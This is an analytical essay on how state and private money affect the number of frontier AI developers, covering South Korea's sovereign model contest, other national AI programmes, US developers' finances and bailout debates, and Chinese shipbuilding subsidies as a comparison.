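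Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* gave the original plan as four teams in the first half of 2026 and three in the second, and the contest has kept to those numbers. The ministry was less firm about which teams those would be. It invited Naver Cloud and NC AI to reapply after they were eliminated, which showed every team that elimination might be temporary.

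Admitting Motif was not itself a rescue, because the contest had never funded it. The decision may also have been good for Korean AI, because the model that scored highest on the index came from a team that a strict elimination contest would have kept out. Dewatripont and Maskin described this drawback of hard budgets.

A company that can count on business from other state programmes has less to fear from a review. Kakao and the telecoms company KT, which both lost in 2025, were among the three winners of a programme to offer AI chatbots to the whole population. The programme's 2027 budget is 250 billion won, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The government is also spending 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips and placing them with Naver Cloud, Kakao and NHN Cloud, according to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative*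 (2026). These companies provide a service in return, so the money is not a bailout.

### What the dropped teams did next

Naver didn't need the ministry's chips. NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, published before the first review, said Naver was adding 60,000 of Nvidia's processors, about sixty times what the ministry now gives a team. In July 2026, six months after its elimination, NAVER (2026) announced with Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield that it would expand a planned AI data centre from 55 to 200 megawatts. The expansion shows that Naver was not short of money, though it does not prove that Naver is still training large base models, because other companies will use some of the capacity.

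Motif is a better test of whether state support matters, because it is small and had 768 state-funded chips while it built its model. Ryu said the ministry planned no special help for Motif, which can still apply to other programmes. If Motif can't pay for its next model, South Korea will have enforced a hard budget constraint on the team with the highest index score.

### From a contest to one large bet

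By the autumn of 2026 the government had concluded that a contest would not produce a frontier model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown officials how fast the leading developers were moving. The contest will continue, but its final review has moved from the end of 2026 to February 2027. The government also plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier programme that starts in March.

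김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, reports that parliament passed the budget on 2 December and gives the sum as 4.6 trillion won. The budget plan had set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips and 800 billion for data, a total of 4.65 trillion, so the two figures are probably the same money rounded differently.

The new programme is more than a hundred times the size of one team's current six-month allocation, and the government will buy shares instead of lending chips. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu wants private investors to match the state's money. He said companies and experts agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources to keep up. Start-ups and companies outside the contest can apply, but Ryu is considering some advantage for the two finalists because of what the ministry had led them to expect.

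Concentrating funds on one developer may be the only way to afford a frontier model, but it removes most of the pressure that the contest put on developers. If the chosen developer falls behind, there will be no rival team to take over its chips. The state will own shares whose value depends on the next payment, much as Hynix's creditors did after swapping debt for shares. The Korea Development Bank, which refinanced Hynix's bonds in 2001, will vet the investment. Private co-investors could impose some discipline by refusing to pay again, provided the state doesn't cover their share.

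Political commitment could also make the programme harder to stop. Bae told parliament that he had proposed it himself, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. When an opposition member asked for records of who had decided what, Bae replied that some of the minutes were not yet in order.

None of the Korean teams clearly passes the twelve-month test for a frontier developer. Ryu called parity with the American companies unrealistic and made coming close to China's best models the new programme's goal, which implies that existing Korean models are not yet close. Motif has the strongest case. It says its model performs about as well as larger Chinese open models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Motif could trail China's best by about eight months and still qualify.

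A successful frontier programme could leave South Korea with fewer developers. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that companies and public bodies would probably choose a Korean frontier model over the contest winners' models. South Korea would then gain one frontier developer, but its other developers would lose customers at home.

### When every country wants its own

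A government that backs a single developer does not crowd its own market, but when several governments do this, the number of developers worldwide can still rise. Suppose four developers can cover their costs from sales alone, and ten other countries each value having a developer at home at $3 billion a year. If such a developer loses $2 billion a year, all ten governments will cover the loss, and the world has up to fourteen developers. If rising training costs push the loss to $4 billion, none of the ten will cover it, and the total falls back to four. Subsidies motivated by national pride can therefore support many developers at first but very few once losses exceed what governments are willing to pay.

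So far most governments have paid for something cheaper than a frontier developer.

| Country | Developer | State money and date | At the frontier in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Bpifrance, the public investment bank, joined a €1.7 billion round in September 2025; its share is not public | Borderline |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory | $300 million pledged for open-source models, February 2024 | No |
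| Saudi Arabia | Humain, founded by the country's sovereign wealth fund | Launched in May 2025; no total published | No |
| Japan | Several, then one new company | About 8.4 billion yen for computing, February 2024; about 1 trillion yen over five years, planned in December 2025 | No |
| India | Sarvam AI and eleven other teams by September 2025 | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the whole national AI programme, approved in March 2024 | No |

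Mistral comes closest to the frontier, and it depends least on the state. The lithography company ASML supplied €1.3 billion of its €1.7 billion funding round, so Mistral could almost certainly have raised most of the money without Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. Mistral trains its own large base models, but in early 2026 they were about a year behind the best American ones.

The Emirati institute's Falcon was among the strongest open-weight models in 2023, but the institute's later models have been much smaller. Gulf governments have also put money into developers that were already at the frontier. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Such investments don't add a developer, and they may make it more expensive for national developers to catch up.

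India's programme spreads its budget across model development, shared computing, training and start-up funding. Its teams mostly aim to build models that work well in Indian languages, which is a sensible goal and much cheaper than matching the leaders.

Japan has moved from many small grants to one large project, as South Korea is now doing. Its industry ministry began by paying for computing at seven companies and research institutions. The later plan would support a new company, with SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks among those involved, to build a model with a trillion parameters. The plan's trillion yen over five years comes to 200 billion a year, or roughly $1.3 billion at the exchange rate when the plan became public. That is slightly less than the estimated cost of a single frontier training run in 2026, and training costs are still rising. Unless private partners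 cover most of the cost, Japan will have to decide whether to provide more money well before the five years end.

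## The United States: private backers, federal stakes and the question of rescue

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). South Korea's new $3.5 billion frontier programme would cover about four weeks of that shortfall. OpenAI, like the other American developers, gets its money mostly from private investors and customers. The United States is therefore the closest available test of how many frontier developers a market supports when no government keeps them open.

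### Five developers, three of them with rich parents

By late 2026 the United States had five frontier developers. The third-quarter results in the table come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*; Mowshowitz; and Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

| Developer | Who pays for training | Third quarter of 2026 | At the frontier? |
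|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors; public shareholders since November 2026 | Operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.8 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | Operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion | Yes |
| Google | Its other businesses | No separate accounts for its models | Yes |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX | SpaceX as a whole: operating profit of $2.79 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion | Probably |
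| Meta | Its other businesses | No separate accounts for its models | Probably |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also train base models and might pass the twelve-month test, but their main AI business is supplying the others with computing power.

Early in 2024 the United States had five or six frontier AI developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were already at the frontier, xAI had recently released its first model, and a start-up called Inflection said its newest model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4. That March, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff and paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection turned to selling services to businesses, so the deal removed a developer from the frontier although nobody had bought the company. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger before allowing it.

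Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI in August. Neither start-up was clearly at the frontier, so these deals probably did not change the number of frontier developers. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 did not change it either, because SpaceX had no models of its own.

Hiring deals reduce what founders lose when their companies fail, which weakens the discipline that Dewatripont and Maskin described. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a small profit, and Mustafa Suleyman, one of its founders, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. An American founder whose company fails can reasonably hope for a senior job at a larger one, whereas a Chinese founder who signed a redemption clause may lose his savings.

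The number of developers has thus hardly changed in almost three years, although training costs would have risen about thirtyfold at a growth rate of 3.5 times a year. Revenue explains much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $17.6 billion in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI expects $35 billion, and Anthropic took in $33.1 billion in the first nine months. Together, these figures are nearly four times the 2025 total, even without Anthropic's last quarter. In the first section's terms, V has lately grown about as fast as F.

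But three of the five can draw on a parent's other income. Only Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI sales and outside investment, and by that narrower count the American market has already consolidated considerably. New start-ups can still find money. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each raised about $2 billion in 2025 before they had a product, which is enough to enter the field but not to stay long.

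### Two loss-makers and their investors

Yap reports more than $380 billion in venture money for American AI companies since 2023. A large part of it went to very few companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round early in 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Together, these rounds equal almost half of the $380 billion.

Anthropic no longer appears to need rescue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, but more than $2 by the second quarter of 2026. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, which Nolan reports would have been a profit of $1.6 billion without share-based pay and donations of shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News'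 *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and more than $100 billion according to Dina, who may be counting additional shares.

OpenAI is the better test of a soft budget constraint, because it missed a target. Its cash shortfall for 2026 will be about 80 per cent larger than it had forecast. In September it sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Too few investors came forward, so OpenAI cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, enough to cover three months of its 2026 shortfall, and had given investors more time to decide.

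One would expect a lower price and a smaller sum from patient investors who can refuse. The new price is still nearly 50% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money earlier in the year, so investors have rejected a larger increase but have not abandoned the company. Some of their caution had little to do with OpenAI. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) describes a week when AI-related shares fell sharply as investors questioned spending on data centres.

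A financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, which suggests a softer constraint. An investor who pays again because the new shares are a good buy is being patient, but one who pays mainly to protect the shares it already owns is in the same position as the backer in the first section who has already spent 10.

### When the supplier is also an investor

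The large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have a further reason to put in more money. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total spending, according to 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. Microsoft also owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the developer reorganised that year. If Microsoft invests more, some of that money is therefore likely to return to it as rent.

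Suppose a developer needs another 10 and offers shares that will be worth only 7. An ordinary investor would refuse, but a cloud company can gain from the deal because the developer will spend the 10 on renting its machines, which cost 6 to supply. The cloud company pays out 10, gets 10 back, spends 6 and receives shares worth 7, for a net gain of 1.

This holds only if the machines would otherwise stand idle. If another customer would rent them for 10, the cloud company earns 4 by serving that customer and should let the developer fail. Private funding of this kind is therefore softest when computing power is in surplus. Computing power was scarce for most of 2026, but The Information reported in early December that servers were going unsold and rental prices were falling.

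A large existing stake makes a second payment more attractive. Fortune (2026) estimated that Amazon owns perhaps 15 to 18 per cent of Anthropic, worth $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's June valuation. If a developer's failure would reduce the value of a cloud company's existing shares by 5, then buying new shares worth 7 to prevent that failure is worth 12 to the company, and it will pay 10 for them even when its machines are busy.

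Amazon's agreements with Anthropic tie finance directly to sales. Besides investing $8 billion, Amazon offers a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing power, and it has an option to invest another $5 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The two companies agreed on these terms in advance, so this is vendor finance rather than a rescue, though the same arrangement would make a rescue easy to organise.

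Long contracts also turn suppliers into something like creditors. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in Anthropic's prospectus and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of them by value, or about $441 billion. That is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that an earlier draft put the commitments at $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. If Anthropic uses less than it promised Google, it owes Google the shortfall. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would have to choose between enforcing the contracts and reducing the bill to keep a customer, much as Hynix's banks did.

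SpaceX faces the opposite pressure. Its AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, including rent from Anthropic and Google for computing power. SpaceX cannot rent a chip to a rival while using it to train xAI's Grok models. If rivals pay more for the chips than SpaceX can earn by using them for Grok, an owner interested only in profit would stop training Grok. Musk, who controls SpaceX, may want a frontier model for other reasons.

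### Who loses, and who can walk away

A private backer can thus be as reluctant as a Chinese city to stop funding a company, but they differ in whose money they lose and how long they can continue.

| Backer | Who bears a further loss | Can it stop paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | The fund's clients | Yes, at each funding round |
| Cloud company with a stake | Its shareholders | Yes, but it loses a customer and part of its stake |
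| Parent company | Its shareholders | Yes, if whoever controls it agrees |
| Guarantor of a developer's debt | Its shareholders | Not until the debt is repaid |
| Government | Taxpayers | Usually yes in law, but officials may pay a political price |

Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, is a guarantor of this kind. A company set up to buy these chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If the payments stop, Broadcom must cover the debt it guaranteed, although no government has promised anything.

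Unlike taxpayers, shareholders who dislike a company's support for a developer can sell their shares, and the falling price puts pressure on managers. Private backers also have budget constraints. Even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A backer that pays for several failures will eventually have to answer to its lenders, while a national government can keep borrowing or raising taxes for much longer.

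Foreign state money blurs the distinction. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue are leading OpenAI's current funding round. If the Emirati investors include state funds such as MGX, which invested in OpenAI in 2024, the Emirati public would bear some of any losses. A Gulf fund has no local OpenAI workforce to protect, so it can probably withdraw more easily than Hefei could from NIO, though it may value access to the technology.

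### The Intel stake and other federal help

The best-known recent case of American state ownership in technology is Intel. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take just under 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, without a board seat. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The government funded the purchase with $5.7 billion in grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion already promised for secure military chips.

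This deal is hard to call a rescue, because Congress had already approved the money and private investors were paying more per share. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank had agreed a few days earlier to buy $2 billion of shares at $23 each, and Nvidia agreed in September to invest $5 billion at $23.28. However, the deal cancelled the government's right to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits from them, conditions that could have hardened Intel's budget constraint. It also gave the government shares that would lose value if Intel failed.

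Federal contracts with AI developers are small by comparison. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, an amount that would cover less than two days of OpenAI's 2026 shortfall.

Help with power and sites matters more and is available to many companies. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres in 2025, and President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. That November the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. A tax law passed in July 2025 also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. The deduction is worth most to companies with taxable profits, so it helps Google and Meta sooner than OpenAI. A subsidy that favours developers with profitable parents could make independent ones less likely to survive,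 although none of these measures is a rescue.

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI had proposed donating shares to a public wealth fund. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that all the leading companies give 5 per cent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point. By early December, none of these ideas appears to have led to a federal stake in a frontier developer or a federal guarantee for one.

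A donated stake would bring money to the government, but it could later soften the developer's budget constraint by giving officials a reason to rescue it. At OpenAI's current valuation, 5 per cent is worth $62.5 billion, and officials might spend heavily to protect it. Holding 5 per cent of every leading developer would weaken this motive, because if OpenAI failed and its customers moved to rivals, the government's other shares would rise and make up part of the loss.

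### The backstop dispute

The question of rescue became public on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, discussed how to pay for chips and data centres at a Wall Street Journal event. She said OpenAI hoped for support from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and described a federal "backstop", or guarantee, that would make borrowing cheaper.

A government loan guarantee lowers the borrower's interest rate from the first day, even if nobody ever claims on it. Suppose a borrower has a 10 per cent chance of failing within a year and leaving its lender with nothing. A lender that wants to earn 5 per cent on average must charge about 16.7 per cent. If the government promises to repay the loan should the borrower fail, the lender can charge 5 per cent, and taxpayers carry the risk.

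Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". Her point, she said, was that government and industry both had a part to play. The next day David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. He added that he did not think anyone had really asked for a bailout, but that the administration wanted to make permits and power easier to get.

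Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. In an October letter, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. That request was consistent with refusing a rescue, because a tax credit is a fixed subsidy.

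Some critics found the denials less convincing because of an interview published at about the same time, in which Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort, given the size of AI's likely economic effects. He later said he had meant catastrophes such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack, not companies that built too many data centres.

### Could a developer become too important to fail?

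The case for expecting a rescue rests on four premises:

1. A large developer's failure would hurt many people who never invested in it.
2. Other developers could not replace it quickly.
3. The government would therefore pay to save it.
4. Lenders and managers already expect this and act on it.

The harm could spread. Suppliers have built data centres for customers that may not be able to pay, and both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to borrow more. SpaceX's debt alone may rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to a forecast Gerut cites. However, the biggest suppliers are among the richest companies in the world, and their shareholders can absorb large losses. AI developers also have no depositors, whereas a bank's failure spreads within days because depositors at other banks panic and withdraw their money. The risk of wider harm grows as pension funds and insurers lend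 more of the money.

A failed AI developer looks easier to replace than a bank or an electricity grid. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can also choose other models. The data centres a failed developer had rented would still exist, and rivals could use them to serve its customers. Military users might find it harder to switch, but officials seem willing to do without a leading developer. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, and the two have been fighting in court since.

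Even a government that needs the service can save it without saving the company. In 2009 the Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors, and the old shareholders lost their entire investment while the factories kept running. Wuxi treated Suntech's investors and factory much the same way. A frontier developer would be harder to save this way because it needs money for each new generation of models. At OpenAI's present rate, $50 billion would last about thirteen months. A government that only wanted to keep the existing service open could stop paying for new training, and the company would then survive but stop developing frontier models.

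The premise about expectations matters most for today's budgets, and there is some evidence against it. In the lending example, lenders who saw an even chance of a rescue would charge about 10.5 per cent instead of 16.7, even if no one had promised one. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, and Dina reports that borrowing is expensive for it, so lenders do not seem to expect a federal rescue. OpenAI's trouble selling shares is weaker evidence, because shareholders might lose everything even in a rescue that repaid lenders in full.

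Sacks's answer also depends on having several developers. The government can let one of five fail and expect the others to take its customers, but with only two it would have much more reason to pay for a rescue, because it might otherwise be left with a single supplier. Lenders could foresee this and offer the last two cheaper credit than any new rival could get. Consolidation could then soften budgets that were fairly hard at first, as in Segal's model, where the government will not let a monopolist fail.

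## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

China has about eight frontier developers and the United States has five. The two countries differ in their customers, access to chips and private investors' wealth as well as in state money, so comparing the counts does not isolate the effect of state money. Measuring that effect requires an estimate of how many firms an industry would have had without the money. Nobody seems to have made one for AI, but three economists have made one for Chinese shipbuilding.

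### How many shipyards the subsidies added

In 2000 China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. The national government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, twelve provinces also made it a priority, and by 2009 China's share had reached 53 per cent, according to *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024). Governments supported the industry with cheap coastal land, quick permits, cheap steel, loans and finance for buyers, but none published the total value of this support.

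*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) therefore infers the subsidies from how the yards behaved. It uses quarterly data from 1998 to 2013 on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards. A profit-maximizing yard takes orders until the next ship would cost more to build than it would sell for. Suppose ships sell for 100, and a yard of a certain size, age and location used to stop at five orders because a sixth ship would have cost 115 to build. If a similar yard takes the sixth order after 2006, with ship and steel prices unchanged, something must have lowered the cost of building that ship by at least 15.

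The same reasoning applies to entry. A founder opens a yard if the profits she expects over its lifetime exceed the cost of opening it. If many more founders open yards than expected profits can explain, the cost of opening one has probably fallen. The economists estimated this cost before and after each policy change and treated the drop as the subsidy.

| Kind of support | Estimated size | Total for 2006 to 2013, billion yuan | Extra lifetime profit per 100 yuan, if this were the only support |
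|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 51 to 64 per cent of the cost of opening a yard, depending on the province | 431 | 32 |
| Production | 14 to 18 per cent of the average ship price up to 2008, less afterwards | 156 | 50 |
| Investment | 27 per cent of the basic cost up to 2008, 46 per cent from 2009 | 37 | 74 |

Support totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. With all three kinds in place, each 100 yuan of support raised the yards' lifetime profits by only 18 yuan.

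The estimate for entry support, the largest item, is the least certain. The method counts as support anything that made Chinese yards act as if their costs had fallen. For production, the economists could compare Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones, and the estimate stayed much the same, but they had no such comparison for entry. Some of the entry support was also faster paperwork, which cost the state little.

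An earlier study by Kalouptsidi used a similar approach for one class of cargo ship. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the study found that the Chinese industry would have been half as large without subsidies. The newer estimate implies a smaller effect, with subsidies raising China's share of the world market from 29 to 42 per cent.

The economists then simulated the industry without the subsidies. With subsidies, 143 yards entered between 2006 and 2013 and 38 left, while without them 64 would have entered and 43 would have left. China ended the period with 84 more yards than it would have had without subsidies, and 79 of these came from extra entry. Slower exit accounts for only five, but this probably understates its effect, because the subsidised industry had more yards that could have failed and the model predicted too few exits after 2006.

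Many of the extra yards were inefficient. Yards of above-average efficiency received 82 per cent of the production support but only about half of the entry support. New yards were also more likely than older ones to stand idle. Seventy per cent of the extra Chinese output replaced Japanese and South Korean ships instead of adding to the world total.

Most of this support was available to any shipyard, whether or not it was failing. Those yards therefore had hard budget constraints in the strict sense, and the estimates measure how state money affects the number of firms, not how the expectation of a rescue affects it.

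In 2009 the government stopped accepting applications for new yards, and within a couple of years hardly any were opening. From 2014 it also gave priority for subsidies and bank loans to yards on a "White List", initially sixty of them. Barwick and colleagues simulated a list of the 56 most profitable yards. In their simulation, each 100 yuan spent on those yards from 2014 returned 71 yuan, compared with 37 if every yard received support. Only 31 of the 56 were on the government's list, which favoured state-owned companies, so the real list probably returned less than 71.

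### The cases side by side

The table compares shipbuilding with the industries in the earlier sections. Its fixed-cost entries for ships, cars and polysilicon are rough judgements. The chip figure reflects a roughly 150-fold rise in the cost of a plant over 43 years, from about $200 million in 1983, according to the WTO, to more than $30 billion now, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*.

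| Case | Who paid, and how | Exit rule | Rise in fixed costs | Number of firms | What ended the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ships | Central government and 12 to 16 provinces: land, steel, credit | No new yards after 2009; favoured list from 2014 | Slow | Active yards fell by almost half in 11 years, 2009 to 2020 | The slump after 2008 and the ban on entry |
| Chinese electric cars | Central government and many cities: rebates, tax breaks, shares | Rising standards for rebates, which expired at the end of 2022 | Slow | 486 registered makers in 2019, about 100 producing four years later | Smaller rebates and a price war; spare factories remain |
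| Chinese polysilicon | State banks and cities, mostly in the early years | Energy limits from January 2027 | Slow | No good count for the peak; ten still operating after three years of glut | Nothing yet |
| Memory chips | A few governments: loans, debt relief, shares | None | About 12 per cent a year | About 12 American makers in the mid-1980s, one by 2003 | Rising costs and repeated slumps |
| South Korean AI contest | One ministry: chips and data | One team out every six months | About 3.5-fold a year | Five teams in August 2025, three a year later | The ministry |
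| Chinese language models | Many cities and several rich companies: mainly shares | No common rule; buy-back clauses in most contracts | About 3.5-fold a year | About eleven contenders in early 2025, eight to ten in late 2026 | DeepSeek's cheap model and a price war |
| American AI | Private investors and parent companies | Investors can refuse | About 3.5-fold a year | Five or six in early 2024, five in late 2026 | No clear surplus of firms |

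Many firms appeared when many governments could each afford one, but the field stayed small when a single competitive firm cost more than most governments would pay, even if total spending was very large. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, put the incentive needed to bring one leading-edge chip plant to the United States at $3 billion to $5 billion, and expected it to triple within ten years. He cited a forecast that 28 chipmakers would compete for the American money. But only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make the most advanced logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. The other applicants wanted money for different kinds of chips.

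How a government hands out the money also matters. From the start, South Korea put its shipbuilding support into a few large yards owned by conglomerates. In the years that Barwick and colleagues studied, it gained about one new yard a year, while China gained more than thirty a year at the peak. China is a much bigger country, but its size alone would not explain such a difference.

Sponsors rarely reduced a surplus of firms by choosing which one to drop. South Korea's ministry did so because it had set a timetable before it knew which firms would lose. Elsewhere, weak firms left when their income fell. The Chinese microcar maker Zhidou, for example, declined soon after the state stopped subsidising cars with a range below about 150 kilometres, BNN Bloomberg reports.

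Small firms can survive for a long time without affecting the leaders much. Zhou (2026), in *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"*, counts more than 80 companies still making cars of any kind in China, although ten groups have 84 per cent of sales. The consultancy AlixPartners expects the number of brands to fall more slowly than in other countries because local governments may keep supporting those that can't cover their costs, according to The Standard's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will survive by 2030*.

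A crowded Chinese market can also lose competitors quickly. *From Home Appliances and Solar PV to Smartphones* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of air-conditioner brands on sale in major cities fell from 52 to 34 in the year to July 2008.

A company with 0.1% of the car market still counts as a carmaker, but an AI company with such a small market share would not count as a frontier developer, because it could not pay for the next training run.

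### The case that fits worst

The United States lost only one of its frontier developers, even though training costs rose perhaps thirtyfold in under three years and the government was not keeping any of them open. If the number of firms depended mainly on public sponsors and fixed costs, the country should have lost most of them.

Part of the explanation is that customers' spending grew almost as quickly as costs, and the rest is private backing. Google, Meta and SpaceX each pay for a developer out of other income, as a city might, but with far more money. The number of frontier developers therefore seems to depend on how many backers, public or private, are each able and willing to pay for a whole training run. In China, too, most such backers are private. Hundreds of cities can buy a stake in an AI company, but very few could finance a frontier developer alone.

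Electric cars raise a different doubt, because many cities supported carmakers and yet almost 400 disappeared from the count in four years. Much of that fall may not have been real, because a subsidy for entry attracts some companies that only want the subsidy. Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS said in *The More You Know* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) that "simply giving it a shot and receiving government support" could be a reasonable business model, even for a start-up that never put a car on the road. Early counts of Chinese AI companies may well include some that entered for the same reason.

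Polysilicon fits poorly for another reason. Eight firms, most of them private, control nearly all the usable capacity, yet the glut has lasted for years, so reducing the number of firms does not necessarily reduce the industry's total capacity.

### Why a developer is harder to sustain than a shipyard

If AI training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, they rise 150-fold in four years, an increase that took chip plants 43 years. A city that can pay for half of a frontier training run today could pay for only 4 per cent of one two years later with the same budget. By contrast, a shipyard built with public money in 2006 could still build a competitive cargo ship in 2013, because the technology had been around for decades. State money is therefore much less able to keep an extra AI developer at the frontier, unless the state raises its payments each year or customers cover most of the cost.

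Falling behind also reduces sales more in AI than in cars or solar panels. A carmaker with an older battery can cut its price and sell to local drivers, and a slightly less efficient solar panel still produces power. But business customers who use an AI model over the internet can switch to a better one within days. State money is therefore less effective in AI, because a trailing developer sells so little that its sponsor may have to pay almost the whole cost of the next model.

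Some evidence suggests that a short delay does little harm if the price is low. Wang reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. In March, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though a download brings its developer no money. The figures show that people will use a model that is a few months behind, but they do not show whether users will pay enough to fund its successor.

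The shipbuilding study found no evidence that yards became more efficient through their own experience or that of their rivals. AI developers, however, can catch up more cheaply by studying published models and methods, which lets them avoid some of the failed experiments that the leaders paid for. A given sum of state money can therefore bring a new developer closer to the frontier than if that developer had to work everything out alone.

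The same openness makes it harder for a developer to stay in business. Customers can download a strong model free instead of paying a weaker developer, and Baichuan and 01.AI gave up developing base models after DeepSeek released one. Copying makes it easier for state money to create a developer near the frontier but harder to keep one there. Much of the gain from copying also goes to companies that only adapt other developers' models.

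The chip shortage further reduces the effect of state money. Shipbuilding used less than 1.5 per cent of China's steel, so dozens of extra yards could open without leaving the others short of steel. AI companies already want more chips than they can get, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, according to Epoch AI. Extra money for one developer's chips may therefore leave another developer with too few.

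Researchers can move too, which probably makes state money better at starting developers than at keeping them. A city that paid for a dry dock still has the dock if the shipbuilder fails, but may have nothing to show for researchers' salaries once they leave. A sponsor can start a developer by hiring people who have already trained a large model, but it then has to keep outbidding everyone else for them. If several sponsors compete for the same few people, much of their money goes into higher pay, and they may gain few extra developers.

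An AI developer can leave the frontier without closing. In the shipbuilding model, a yard leaves when it could sell its assets for more than it expects to earn by staying. The average sale value was about 1 billion yuan, while a working yard was worth 3 billion to 4 billion, so few left even in bad years. An AI developer that stops training models can keep its customers and sell them services built on someone else's model. That business may be worth more than staying at the frontier.

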